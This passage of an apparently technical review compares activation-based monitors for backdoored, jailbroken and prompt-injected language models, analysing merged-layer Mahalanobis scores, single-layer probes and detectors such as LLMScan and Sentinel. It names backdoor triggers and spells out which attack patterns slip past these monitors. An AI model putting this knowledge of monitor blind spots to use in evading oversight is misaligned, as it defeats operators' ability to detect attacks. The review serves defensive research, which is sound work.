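Each extra layer adds random variation to $D$, whether or not the attack affects that layer. The following calculations illustrate the size of this effect, assuming 32 independent layers with normally distributed scores and no estimation error, so they aren't predictions for a real model.

For clean prompts, $D^2$ then follows a chi-squared distribution with 32 degrees of freedom. It averages 32, with a standard deviation of 8, and according to the *Chi-Squared Critical Value Table* it exceeds 42.585 for 10 percent of prompts. The threshold for $D$ is therefore about 6.5. An attack that shifts layer $\ell$ by $a_\ell$ standard deviations raises the average of $D^2$ by

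$$\lambda = \sum_\ell a_\ell^2$$

A shift of 3 standard deviations in a single layer adds 9 to the merged score. That is barely more than one standard deviation of the merged score on clean inputs, so the merged detector catches only 41 percent of these attacks. A detector that uses only the affected layer and flags high scores has a threshold of 1.28 standard deviations and catches 96 percent. If it uses a different layer, it catches 10 percent, which is the same as its false positive rate.

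The loss shrinks quickly as the signal grows. Shifts of 3 in two, three and four layers raise the detection rate to 72, 90 and 97 percent respectively. The rate depends only on the sum of the squared shifts, so a shift of 6 in one layer also gives 97 percent. The extra layers don't reduce detection of an attack like the cipher instruction, whose $D$ is far above the threshold.

Even with only two variables, a single-variable test can be more powerful than a combined one. *On the feasibility of parsimonious variable selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test* (2019) examines a classical test that applies the Mahalanobis distance to averages. With two variables and three observations, at least one single-variable test was more powerful than the combined test for a large share of the possible shifts. An operator can benefit from this only if they know which variable to test.

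The detector could also flag a prompt when its single highest layer score is unusually large. To keep false positives at 10 percent over 32 independent layers, the threshold for the maximum has to be about 2.72 standard deviations. These are the detection rates for three kinds of attack:

| Detector | One layer shifted by 3 | Four layers shifted by 3 | All 32 layers shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
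| Distance $D$ | 41% | 97% | 95% |
| Highest layer score | 65% | 98% | 75% |
| One layer, well chosen | 96% | 96% | 39% |
| One layer, badly chosen | 10% | 10% | 39% |

The maximum is much better than the distance when one layer carries the signal, and much worse when every layer carries a little. This matches a well-known rule in statistics that sums of squares suit signals spread over many variables and maxima suit a few strong ones. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) gives a mathematical result supporting this rule, and the book *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) recommends using it to choose between the two kinds of test.

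Using both the sum and the maximum is a reasonable compromise. In simulations from *Adaptive Test for High Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2025), a test that combined the two did well on both concentrated and widespread signals. In the 32-layer example, the operator could set each detector's threshold to give 5 percent false positives and flag a prompt if either score exceeds its threshold. This would catch at least 54 percent of the single-layer attacks and 91 percent of those that shift every layer by 1.

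These figures also show how much depth bands would help if they were reliable. Suppose there are three threats, each of which shifts one known layer by 3, and each at a different depth. Monitoring only the first threat's layer catches 96 percent of its attacks and 10 percent of the others, an average of 39 percent. $D$ averages 41 percent and the maximum averages 65 percent. Monitoring just the three relevant layers, with the threshold raised to keep total false positives at 10 percent, would catch 89 percent. For weak signals, monitoring a few chosen layers would therefore work better than merging all of them with $D$, if the bands can be trusted. The all-layer distance makes more sense when the relevant layers are unknown or the signal covers several layers.

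The thresholds in the published examples differ from those that independent layers would give:

| Model | 10% threshold for independent layers | Email example | Programming example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 | 5.15 | 5.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 4.72 | 6.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 5.75 | 7.82 |

The email thresholds are all lower, probably because the layers are correlated. Some combinations of correlated layers hardly vary, and shrinkage overestimates their variance, so they contribute less to $D$ than an independent layer would. The drawback of monitoring 32 layers may therefore be smaller than in the illustration. Two of the programming thresholds are higher, perhaps because a few harmless questions have very unusual activations. These differences are a good reason to set the threshold from clean data, as Min and colleagues do, rather than from a chi-squared table.

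A Mahalanobis distance also describes the clean prompts by one centre and one pattern of correlations. If those prompts form several distinct groups, a normal prompt from a small group can look abnormal, and an attack that lands between the groups can look normal. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022), a study of detectors for unfamiliar text, suggests that the assumption of a normal distribution may be too strong when a detector combines layers. In its tests, a Mahalanobis score worked best on the last layer alone. The study averaged or joined the layers' hidden states before measuring the distance, so its result doesn't apply directly to merging layer scores.

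### How correlation changes what counts as abnormal

Min and colleagues argue that merging helps because $D$ can be high when an attack spreads over several correlated layers, even if no single layer looks very abnormal. This is true for some attacks, but correlation can also keep $D$ low when many layers share a deviation.

Take two layers whose standardized scores have a correlation of $r$ in clean prompts. The formula for $D$ then becomes

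$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2 r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - r^2} = z_1^2 + \frac{(z_2 - r z_1)^2}{1 - r^2}$$

The second form is easier to interpret. Given the first layer's score $z_1$, the expected score at the second layer is $r z_1$. $D^2$ is the sum of $z_1^2$ and the squared difference between the second layer's actual and expected scores, with that difference measured in standard deviations.

If the correlation is 0.9 and both scores rise from 0 to 3, the predicted score for the second layer is 2.7, with a usual prediction error of $\sqrt{1 - 0.81}$, or about 0.44. The actual score of 3 differs from the prediction by 0.7 times the usual error, so the second layer adds almost nothing to $D$, which is 3.1. If the second layer's score stays at 0 instead, it differs from the prediction by 2.7, or 6.2 times the usual error, and $D$ rises to 6.9, even though the second layer's score is average on its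 own.

| Change in the two layers | $D$, uncorrelated | $D$, correlation 0.9 | $D$, correlation shrunk to 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| One rises by 3, the other stays at 0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| One rises by 3, the other falls by 3 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 9.7 |

The score therefore gives more weight to breaks in the usual pattern than to a shared rise. *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (2010) reports the same behaviour in simulations of the classical test, which gained power slowly when both variables shifted equally and much faster when they shifted in opposite directions. With a correlation above 0.5, the test could also be more powerful when only one variable shifted than when all did. The formula gives the same boundary. $D^2$ is $a^2/(1 - r^2)$ when one layer shifts by $a$ and $2a^2/(1 + r)$ when both do, and the first value is larger exactly when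 $r$ is greater than 0.5.

A shared rise can become almost invisible when there are many layers. If all $L$ layers have the same correlation $r$ with one another and an attack raises each by $a$, then

$$\lambda = \frac{L a^2}{1 + (L - 1) r}$$

For 32 layers and a rise of 1 in each, $\lambda$ is 32 if the layers are independent but only 1.1 if every correlation is 0.9. That correlation lowers the detection rate from 95 to 13 percent, barely above the false positive rate of 10 percent. Even with a rise of 3 in every layer, $D$ detects only 44 percent of attacks. An unweighted average of the 32 layer scores, with its threshold set for the same false positive rate, would detect 97 percent of these larger attacks. $D$ does worse because it also measures departures in the 31 other independent directions, which this attack does not affect.

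Merging helps when small deviations go against the usual correlation between layers. In the two-layer example, a rise of 0.5 in one layer and a fall of 0.5 in the other gives $D = 2.24$, just above the 10 percent threshold of 2.15 for two layers, although neither score would attract attention by itself. The correlation would also make an attack easier to detect if it caused an unusual change at layer 3 but not in the neighbouring layers. An attack that made all the layers somewhat more active would be harder to detect, and longer or more complex harmless prompts might have the same effect. Knowing which kind is more common among real attacks would require the correlations between layer scores for both clean and attack prompts, which Min and colleagues don't report.

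$D$ also treats unusually low scores as abnormal. If the layers are uncorrelated, a score 3 standard deviations below average adds as much to $D$ as one 3 above. A low layer score means the activations are closer to the clean average than usual, so the detector can flag a prompt for being too typical. This could cause false alarms on very plain harmless prompts, but it could also expose an attack that suppresses normal variation.

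*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) describes a detector that avoids this by standardizing the score at each layer, replacing negative values with zero and taking the maximum. In the 32-layer illustration, this catches 65 percent of the single-layer attacks, while a maximum that also reacted to large falls would catch 57 percent. But the detector can't identify a layer whose score is too low given the scores of neighbouring layers, which is the case where $D$ gains most from correlation.

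### Wrong answers on TruthfulQA

Min and colleagues found that their score doesn't detect wrong answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and tested whether $D$ was higher for questions that a model answered incorrectly. The AUROC was 0.57 in Llama-3, 0.58 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Gemma-2, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Calibration and test questions both came from TruthfulQA, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the failure. Merging the layers doesn't explain it either, since no individual layer exceeded 0.62.

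The paper explains the result by distinguishing displacement from dispersion. Attacks displace the layer scores, moving them away from the clean average. Questions that a model gets wrong are supposed to spread the scores more widely without moving their average, and the paper describes $D$ as insensitive to this spread.

The formula doesn't support that last step if the spread is between the layers of one prompt. For uncorrelated layers,

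$$D^2 = L\,(\text{mean}^2 + \text{variance})$$

where the mean and variance are those of the prompt's $L$ layer scores. Take four layers. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 are pure displacement, and scores of 2, −2, 2 and −2 are pure dispersion, yet both give $D = 4$. If every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.9, the first prompt scores 2.1 and the second 12.6, so $D$ is then far more sensitive to dispersion.

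Dispersion can also mean that scores at a given layer vary more across the questions a model gets wrong than across those it gets right. The evidence for this is mixed. On average across layers, the spread was 13 percent larger for wrong answers in Llama-3 and 6 percent larger in Qwen2.5-7B, though the difference in Qwen2.5-7B was not statistically significant. In Gemma-2, the spread was slightly smaller for wrong answers. The paper also reports variance ratios of about 1.5 to 1.7, but these exaggerate the typical difference because they cover only the layers where the difference was significant (8 of 32 in Llama-3, 5 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4 of 42 in Gemma-2).

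A small difference in spread between right and wrong answers would by itself produce a poor AUROC. If both have the same mean but wrong answers have a standard deviation 13 percent larger, the absolute deviation at one layer separates them with an AUROC of about 0.54. With 32 independent layers, $D$ would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but strongly correlated layers add little to one another, so the result would stay closer to 0.54. The 0.57 observed in Llama-3 fits that explanation, so the main problem may be a weak signal that the layers share.

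Two of the models made more errors when $D$ was high. Qwen2.5-7B answered 48 percent correctly in the quarter of questions with the lowest $D$ and 30 percent in the quarter with the highest. Llama-3's accuracy fell from 36 to 21 percent, though not steadily. Gemma-2 did best on the questions with the highest $D$, so an operator couldn't assume that a high $D$ means more errors in a new model.

Min and colleagues also point out that a question may contain nothing unusual and still lead to a wrong answer, and that the error may appear only while the model is writing. Their detector reads a single token position, before the answer begins. Detection is easier with labelled examples and more positions. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, by ffabffrasca, describes ACT-ViT, a network trained to find patterns in activations across layers and tokens. It outperformed probes on several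 sets of hallucinations, or false statements by a model. ACT-ViT learns from examples which patterns accompany errors, so those patterns don't have to be far from the clean average.

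## All-layer detectors compared with single-layer detectors

The gain or loss from merging layers depends on the deviations that real attacks cause. Min and colleagues measured it for backdoors by running their detector on all layers and on one fixed layer. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, they report only all-layer results, which show how well the merged score works but not whether a single layer would work as well.

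### What the all-layer score catches

Across the 54 backdoors that worked as intended, an average of 1.8 percent of triggered prompts got past the detector and produced the planted answer. This rate was 0.7 percent in Gemma-2, 0.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2 percent in Llama-3. The detector also blocked 14.6 percent of clean prompts.

The strongest competitor in these tests was CleanGen, a defence that compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model. It left residual rates of 1.3 percent in Llama-3, 3.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3 percent in Gemma-2. It made only 2 to 4 percent of clean answers incoherent, which burdens ordinary users less than blocking one prompt in seven. However, the operator needs a trusted reference model and enough memory to run both models.

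Results for jailbreaks and injections vary much more between models:

| Share of prompts the all-layer score flags | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Suffix jailbreaks (GCG) | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts in the jailbreak tests | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |
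| Hidden text instructions, both tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious code in emails | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious code in programming questions | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

In Llama-3, the detector flags plain harmful requests only about twice as often as clean prompts. It therefore responds mainly to a jailbreak's wording in that model and will usually miss a plain harmful request, though the model may still refuse it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the detector has its highest detection rates but also raises the most false alarms.

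Malicious code is easy to detect in an email, where code is out of place, and harder to detect in programming questions. Hidden text instructions may be easy to detect because, in the published examples, the injected text begins with a bracketed label marking it as an assistant instruction, and no clean item has such a label. The label can't explain everything, because Llama-3 misses more than half of the code injections in programming questions, and the published example of a miss has the label too. Adding the same label to harmless text would show how much detection depends on it. Kale and Vishwanath ran a test of this kind on probes, and the standard ones flagged nearly all of the harmless notices.

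### One fixed layer against all layers

The single-layer version of the detector reads only the third layer from the end, which is layer 29 in Llama-3, 25 in Qwen2.5-7B, 39 in Gemma-2 and 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. It uses the same per-layer score, 200 calibration examples and 10 percent target for false positives. These are averages over all 14 backdoors per model:

| | Residual attack success: one layer | All layers | False positives: one layer | All layers |
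|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B figures include the two defective models, in which the single-layer and all-layer detectors both miss more than three quarters of the attacks. Without those two models, the residual rates in Llama-3 are 4.1 percent for one layer and 4.2 percent for all layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, they are 2.4 percent for one layer and 1.3 percent for all layers.

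Nearly all of the advantage of merging comes from Qwen2.5-7B. On the 40 backdoors that remain after excluding that model and the two defective ones, merging lowers the residual rate from 2.2 to 2.0 percent compared with the single layer, but raises the share of clean prompts blocked from 11.5 to 14.4 percent. An operator of one of the three remaining models would have little reason to prefer the merged score.

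In Qwen2.5-7B, the single layer leaves a residual rate above 5 percent for six of the 14 backdoors:

| Backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B | Best layer | Residual rate: layer 25 | All layers | False positives: layer 25 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, "Discussing OpenAI" | 18 | 70.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Insult, sentence structure | 23 | 48.2% | 1.5% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Refusal, one of several triggers | 23 | 33.5% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
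| Insult, "Current year: 2024" | 9 | 17.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Insult, one of several triggers | 25 | 10.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 15 | 9.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Min and colleagues attribute the three worst failures to signals in the middle of the network, far from layer 25, but their own list of best layers doesn't really support this. Two of the three backdoors show most clearly at layer 23, and layer 25 catches every attack from two other backdoors whose best layer is 9. An operator therefore can't predict how well one layer will do from where the signal is strongest, because the signal may be nearly as strong in many layers or may drop sharply just after its peak.

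For the worst backdoor, the merged score had the advantage of a looser threshold, which blocked 14.5 percent of clean prompts compared with 8 percent for the single layer. If clean and triggered prompts both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, loosening the single layer's threshold to match that false positive rate would lower its residual rate from 70 to about 57 percent, which would still leave a very large gap. For the insult backdoor triggered by a sentence structure, the merged score misses far fewer attacks and also raises fewer false alarms, so the comparison needs no adjustment.

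The single layer's false positive rate also differs between the two payloads, which the overall average doesn't show. In Qwen2.5-7B, the single layer blocks an average of 18.9 percent of clean prompts when the planted answer is an insult and 8.9 percent when it is a refusal. The merged score's rate varies less, at 16.4 and 14.1 percent. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B show the same pattern. The single layer therefore misses some refusal backdoors because its threshold flagged fewer prompts than intended.

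Single-layer detectors have their clearest advantage over all-layer detectors in Llama-3. When several triggers scattered through a prompt cause a refusal, the residual rate is 0.5 percent using layer 29 alone and 30 percent using all layers, at similar false positive rates (9.5 and 10 percent). When "BadMagic" triggers the refusal, the residual rate is 1 percent with a single layer and 12 percent with all layers, even though the all-layer detector blocks more than twice as many clean prompts. In Qwen2.5-14B, layer 45 has an AUROC of 0.989 for the insult backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024". The residual rate is 2 percent using only that layer and 10 percent using all 48. Such a loss is expected when a few layers carry the signal and the others add mostly noise.

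Merging does reduce the risk of a high residual rate. Among the 54 working backdoors, the merged score leaves a residual rate above 5 percent in five cases, the worst at 30 percent, compared with nine cases for the single layer, the worst at 70 percent. An operator who can't test for backdoors in advance may reasonably accept a few more false alarms to reduce that risk.

### Missing comparisons

The third layer from the end is only one of many an operator could choose. Min and colleagues report no residual rates for the best single layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging beats a well-chosen layer. Finding the best layer for each backdoor requires triggered prompts, which an operator normally doesn't have. It would be fairer to choose a layer using some backdoors and test it on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 22 or 23 might have avoided several of the failures at layer 25.

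They also don't test the maximum of the layer scores as a detector. It did better than $D$ in the earlier calculations when one layer carried the signal, so it would be worth testing on the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B backdoors that a single layer detects but the merged score misses.

There are no error bars, because repeating the experiments would mean training dozens more backdoored models. The large gap in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't depend on a single backdoor. Without the worst one, the averages are still 9.9 percent for one layer and 1.0 percent for all layers. The difference in Qwen2.5-14B is much less certain, since most of it comes from one refusal backdoor that the single-layer detector misses 15 percent of the time. Recalibrating both detectors on other samples of 200 clean prompts would at least show how much the thresholds vary, without training new models.

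A further experiment on Llama-3 suggests that there is a better way to combine the layers. Min and colleagues trained several classifiers on the standardized layer scores, using labelled triggered prompts from all but one kind of backdoor, and tested them on the remaining kind. The best, a small neural network, lowered the average residual rate from 9.4 to 5.6 percent (including the defective model). Its input was still one score per layer, so the improvement came from how it combined them. However, the paper doesn't give the network's false positive rate.

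Another of these classifiers, based on decision trees, gave 58 percent of its feature importance to the third layer from the end. This is surprising for Llama-3, whose best layers range from 3 to 29. However, when neighbouring layers carry similar information, a tree-based classifier may rely mostly on one of them, so the other layers may still be useful.

Min and colleagues also used known attacks to choose what the detector measures, although it needs no attack examples once it is built. They compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3, including attention entropy and activation size, and chose the inter-layer difference because it best separated triggered from clean prompts. The results on the other three models are therefore a better test than the Llama-3 results of how the detector would do on an unfamiliar model.

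### What a supervised detector adds

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues compared the all-layer score with LLMScan, a detector that skips each layer in turn and records how the model's scores for the first word of the answer change. It then replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time with a dummy token and records how attention changes. A small neural network, trained separately for each model and type of attack, uses these measurements to recognize attacks.

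The difference is largest on plain harmful requests:

| AUROC on plain harmful requests | All-layer score | LLMScan | Average gap over all four kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.647 | 0.986 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.805 | 0.988 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.937 | 0.981 | 0.03 |

LLMScan is close to perfect on every model, so the narrowing gap comes from improvement in the all-layer score. Min and colleagues link this improvement to model size. The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen2.5 models because they belong to the same family, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

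The Llama-3 result shows that the model reacts differently to harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and that the all-layer score misses most of the difference, but it doesn't show why the score misses it. LLMScan trains on labelled attacks, but it also takes different measurements and can use their direction, while the all-layer score keeps only the size of each layer's deviation. Training a classifier on the layer scores for these same prompts would show how much of LLMScan's advantage comes from labels and how much from better measurements.

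LLMScan's near-perfect results also deserve some caution. Its classifier is trained on 70 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest, about 30 plain harmful requests and 15 DAN prompts per test. Like many of the single-layer probes, it may also partly detect alarming topics or a familiar role-play template.

LLMScan also needs much more computation than the all-layer score. It runs one ordinary forward pass, one for each skipped layer and up to 64 for the replaced tokens. That is up to 32 + 64 + 1 = 97 passes per prompt for Llama-3 and up to 113 for Qwen2.5-14B. In the researchers' tests, it took between 4.7 and 25 seconds per prompt, depending on the model and hardware. The all-layer score reuses the forward pass the model makes anyway and slowed the system by less than 0.1 percent. An operator could run the all-layer score on every prompt and LLMScan only on doubtful ones, but prompts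 with an entirely normal score would then not get the second check.

### The path from layer to layer

A detector can also use the order of the layers. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ does not, since renumbering the layers would leave it unchanged. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) instead tracks how a prompt's resemblance to harmful prompts changes from layer to layer.

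They used labelled prompts to find a harm direction $v_\ell$ at each layer. It is based on the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless hidden state, adjusted for how much prompts vary within each group:

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right), \qquad p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|v_\ell\|}$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the within-group covariance, shrunk with the Ledoit–Wolf method, and $p_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the prompt's last-token hidden state and the harm direction. A small neural network classifies the sequence of $p_\ell$ values using seven features, such as the final value, the share of steps that go up, and the first layer at which $p_\ell$ exceeds a threshold.

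In an invented model with five layers, two prompts can end at the same value by different paths:

| $p_\ell$ at layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steps that go up | First layer above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 2 of 4 | 4 |

A detector that reads only the last layer can't tell these prompts apart, but one that reads the whole path can.

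In practice, the path helps only a little. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The table gives it on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
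| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Best eight layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Detectors that use all layers beat the best single-layer detector by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This is a harder test than the backdoor comparison, which used a fixed layer, because here the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results. The gain is probably real, since they found differences of 0.5 points or more to be statistically significant, but a detector that uses eight layers achieves at least half of it. A detector that uses only the last layer, which requires no search, is within 2 points of the all-layer detector on every model.

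The full detector also beats two earlier kinds of activation classifier. On average, it scores 2.8 to 4.6 points higher than the better of the two, depending on the model. Most of that improvement must come from something other than merging layers, because the new method is already much better than the earlier classifiers when it uses only one well-chosen layer.

The path is more useful for jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, the OLMo2 score rises from 96.3 with only the last layer's value to 98.4 with all seven features. Mohammad and Bayazıt also tried taking the highest $p_\ell$ over all layers, a simple rule that the backdoor comparison didn't include. In Llama it scored 85.9, halfway between the best single layer and the full detector. With 200 harmless tokens added to the end of the jailbreaks, it outperformed the full detector, 83.8 to 81.5.

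Part of the detector's performance doesn't depend on finding a harm direction. With random directions in place of the trained ones, it still scored between 76.9 and 79.9. The seven features of a random path evidently carry some information about the prompt, perhaps its length or format, that separates the two classes in these datasets.

The study also reports that jailbreaks first cross the threshold at about layer 7, while prompts involving social stereotypes do so at about layer 19. The stereotype paths are also much less regular, with 58 percent of steps going up compared with 83 percent for jailbreaks. The gap in depth may mean that different threats become visible at different layers, but it could also arise because stereotype prompts resemble the training examples only slightly. Such prompts will cross a fixed threshold late wherever the model first represents their harmful content.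 The study itself suggests that its harm direction fits stereotypes poorly.

### Choosing a few layers

If most layers add little, a detector might do better without them. In one set of backdoor tests, in *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues), using all layers was consistently worse than using a few. The tests used language models fine-tuned to classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative, with backdoors that switched the predicted class.

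Earlier detectors for such models had already combined layers. DAN, from 2022, measures how far an input's features are from those of clean examples across all layers. BadActs, from 2024, counts the neurons whose activations fall outside their normal range. Hu and colleagues also measured distance from clean examples, but used only the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data. In a film-review classifier, those would be the layers where positive and negative reviews form the tightest groups and lie farthest apart. The operator needs labelled clean reviews but no triggered ones.

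They combined this distance with a second score, based on the changes from layer to layer. These changes form a matrix with one row per step, and the score is the largest singular value as a share of the total:

$$S = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values is high when the changes in the hidden state all point in nearly the same direction. For example, singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.6, while 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.3. The assumption is that a backdoor pushes the hidden state steadily towards the attacker's class.

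The layer comparison covered four backdoors in each of three models, all trained on film reviews. Averaging the published AUROCs over the four backdoors gives:

| Layers used for the distance | BERT | BART | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.790 | 0.663 | 0.767 |
| Last half | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.961 |
| All layers | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Three chosen layers | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.962 |

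Using all layers was worse than using either the last half or the three chosen layers in all 12 tests. The chosen layers weren't always the best. On the Llama model's sentence-structure backdoor, they reached 0.929, while the last half reached 0.989. The study didn't test a detector that uses only one layer.

This is the clearest evidence that extra layers can hurt, but it doesn't apply directly to the detector of Min and colleagues. Hu and colleagues take the average or maximum of the layer distances and standardize only the combined result. Suppose that clean prompts have independent distances of 100 ± 10 at an early layer and 20 ± 1 at a late one. An attack that adds 5 to the late layer's distance moves that distance by five standard deviations. But it raises the average by only 2.5, which is half a standard deviation, because most of the average's variation comes from the early layer.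 If each layer were standardized first, the same attack would raise the average by 3.5 standard deviations. Repeating the comparison with standardized distances would test whether the early layers are useless or merely badly weighted.

The task also favours late layers. Every backdoor here changes the model's class prediction, and the models have learned to separate the classes in their later layers. A chat model answering open questions has no such classes, so an operator couldn't use the same rule to choose layers.

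Adding the score for layer-to-layer changes usually made little difference. It improved 10 of the 12 results, but nine of those gains were about one point of AUROC or less. The exception was the rare-word backdoor in BART, where the AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.993. The two results that fell were both in the Llama model. Layer-to-layer changes can therefore greatly improve a detector in a case where distances fail, but these tests give no reason to expect a general improvement.

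Researchers who have labelled attacks can choose layers for a detector that complement one another. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, introduces a detector called Sentinel that does this. Sentinel starts with a probe at every layer and discards the less accurate ones. It then compares how the remaining probes react when harmful prompts are reworded, for instance to claim that the content is fictional, and drops layers whose probes react alike. A final classifier uses the joined hidden states of five to eight layers, which for Llama-3.1-8B are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

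Probes at different layers missed different prompts. In Qwen3-4B, probes in early layers detected most harmful prompts that began with a claim of being fictional, while probes in the last layers missed most of them. This is a good reason to combine layers, because an attacker's wording may hide a request from one probe but not from another.

The study doesn't measure how much accuracy the combination adds on ordinary attacks. In its plots, harmful and harmless prompts overlap when only layer 20 is used and separate when several layers are used. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so a classifier may still separate groups that overlap in them. The study's single-layer probes in the deeper layers of Qwen3-4B reached almost perfect AUROCs on held-out data. Replacing Sentinel's chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 90.3 percent. This suggests that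 the choice of layers matters somewhat, but it isn't evidence that several layers are better than one.

The training data would also make a single layer look good. The harmful examples were 1,000 descriptions of explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 generated sentences about the comforts of home. A probe can separate the two sets by subject or vocabulary, which may be why accuracy rises sharply after the first layer.

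Sentinel's accuracy on a collection of toxic and neutral texts is a much weaker result than it looks. It was about 84 percent for every model, higher than that of three other detectors that read the model's internals. But the published precision and recall imply that about 84 percent of the texts are toxic, so labelling every text toxic would have been just as accurate. The same figures imply that the version for Qwen3-4B flagged nearly all of the neutral texts. The AUROCs for the six models, between 0.60 and 0.78 in the main results, better show how well the detector separates the two groups.

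Another option is to choose the layer after the first attack. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robots whose control models turn camera images and instructions into movements. One part checks whether the model's input tokens look normal. The other learns from normal runs to predict how each layer will change the hidden states, and treats a large prediction error as suspicious.

At first, the system checks only the input tokens for attacks. When this check flags a run, the system examines the prediction errors at every layer. If these also indicate an attack, it picks the step between two layers whose error deviates most from the normal range and monitors that step from then on. The choice therefore draws on all layers, while the continued monitoring adds the computation and noise of only one step. This avoids choosing a fixed layer blindly or diluting the signal by merging layers.

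The researchers trained the detector on three robot tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. For three kinds of backdoor, it caught 100, 83.4 and 73.6 percent of backdoored runs and raised false alarms in 0.6, 8.6 and 0 percent of normal runs. For the two harder backdoors, the input check caught more attacks on familiar tasks, while the monitored layer step caught more on unfamiliar ones.

A language-model operator could use the same strategy, provided that another detector catches the first attack. The chosen layer would suit that backdoor, but another backdoor might need a different layer. The operator would also have to choose the layer again after any further training, because Lin and colleagues showed that retraining can change which layers a trigger depends on.

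## Detection under unfamiliar harmless inputs and adaptive attacks

A deployed detector will receive harmless prompts unlike any in its calibration set, as well as attacks from people who know how it works. Most of the results so far come from tests that included neither.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Min and colleagues' detector typically blocks around 15 percent of harmless prompts, above its 10 percent target. If a service using it received 10,000 prompts a day, 10 of them attacks, the detector would block about 1,500 harmless prompts. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, only about one blocked prompt in 150 would be an attack. Meeting the 10 percent target would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. At the 15 percent rate, if false alarms occur at random, someone who sends ten harmless prompts has an 80 percent chance of having at least one blocked.

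The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for half of the blocked prompts to be attacks. An operator can't set the threshold for that rate from 200 clean examples, because only one clean prompt in 1,000 should exceed it.

An average false positive rate doesn't show which prompts a detector blocks. If a tenth of a service's harmless prompts are emails, a detector that blocks all of those emails and nothing else has a false positive rate of 10 percent. This is a real concern because Min and colleagues had to calibrate separately for email and programming tasks. They don't report how many false alarms a general calibration set causes on those tasks. A general assistant receives these tasks mixed together, so its operator would have to sort prompts by task first or calibrate on a mixture. Calibrating on a mixture makes more kinds of activity count as normal, so the detector could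 miss some attacks.

### An attack or just an unusual prompt

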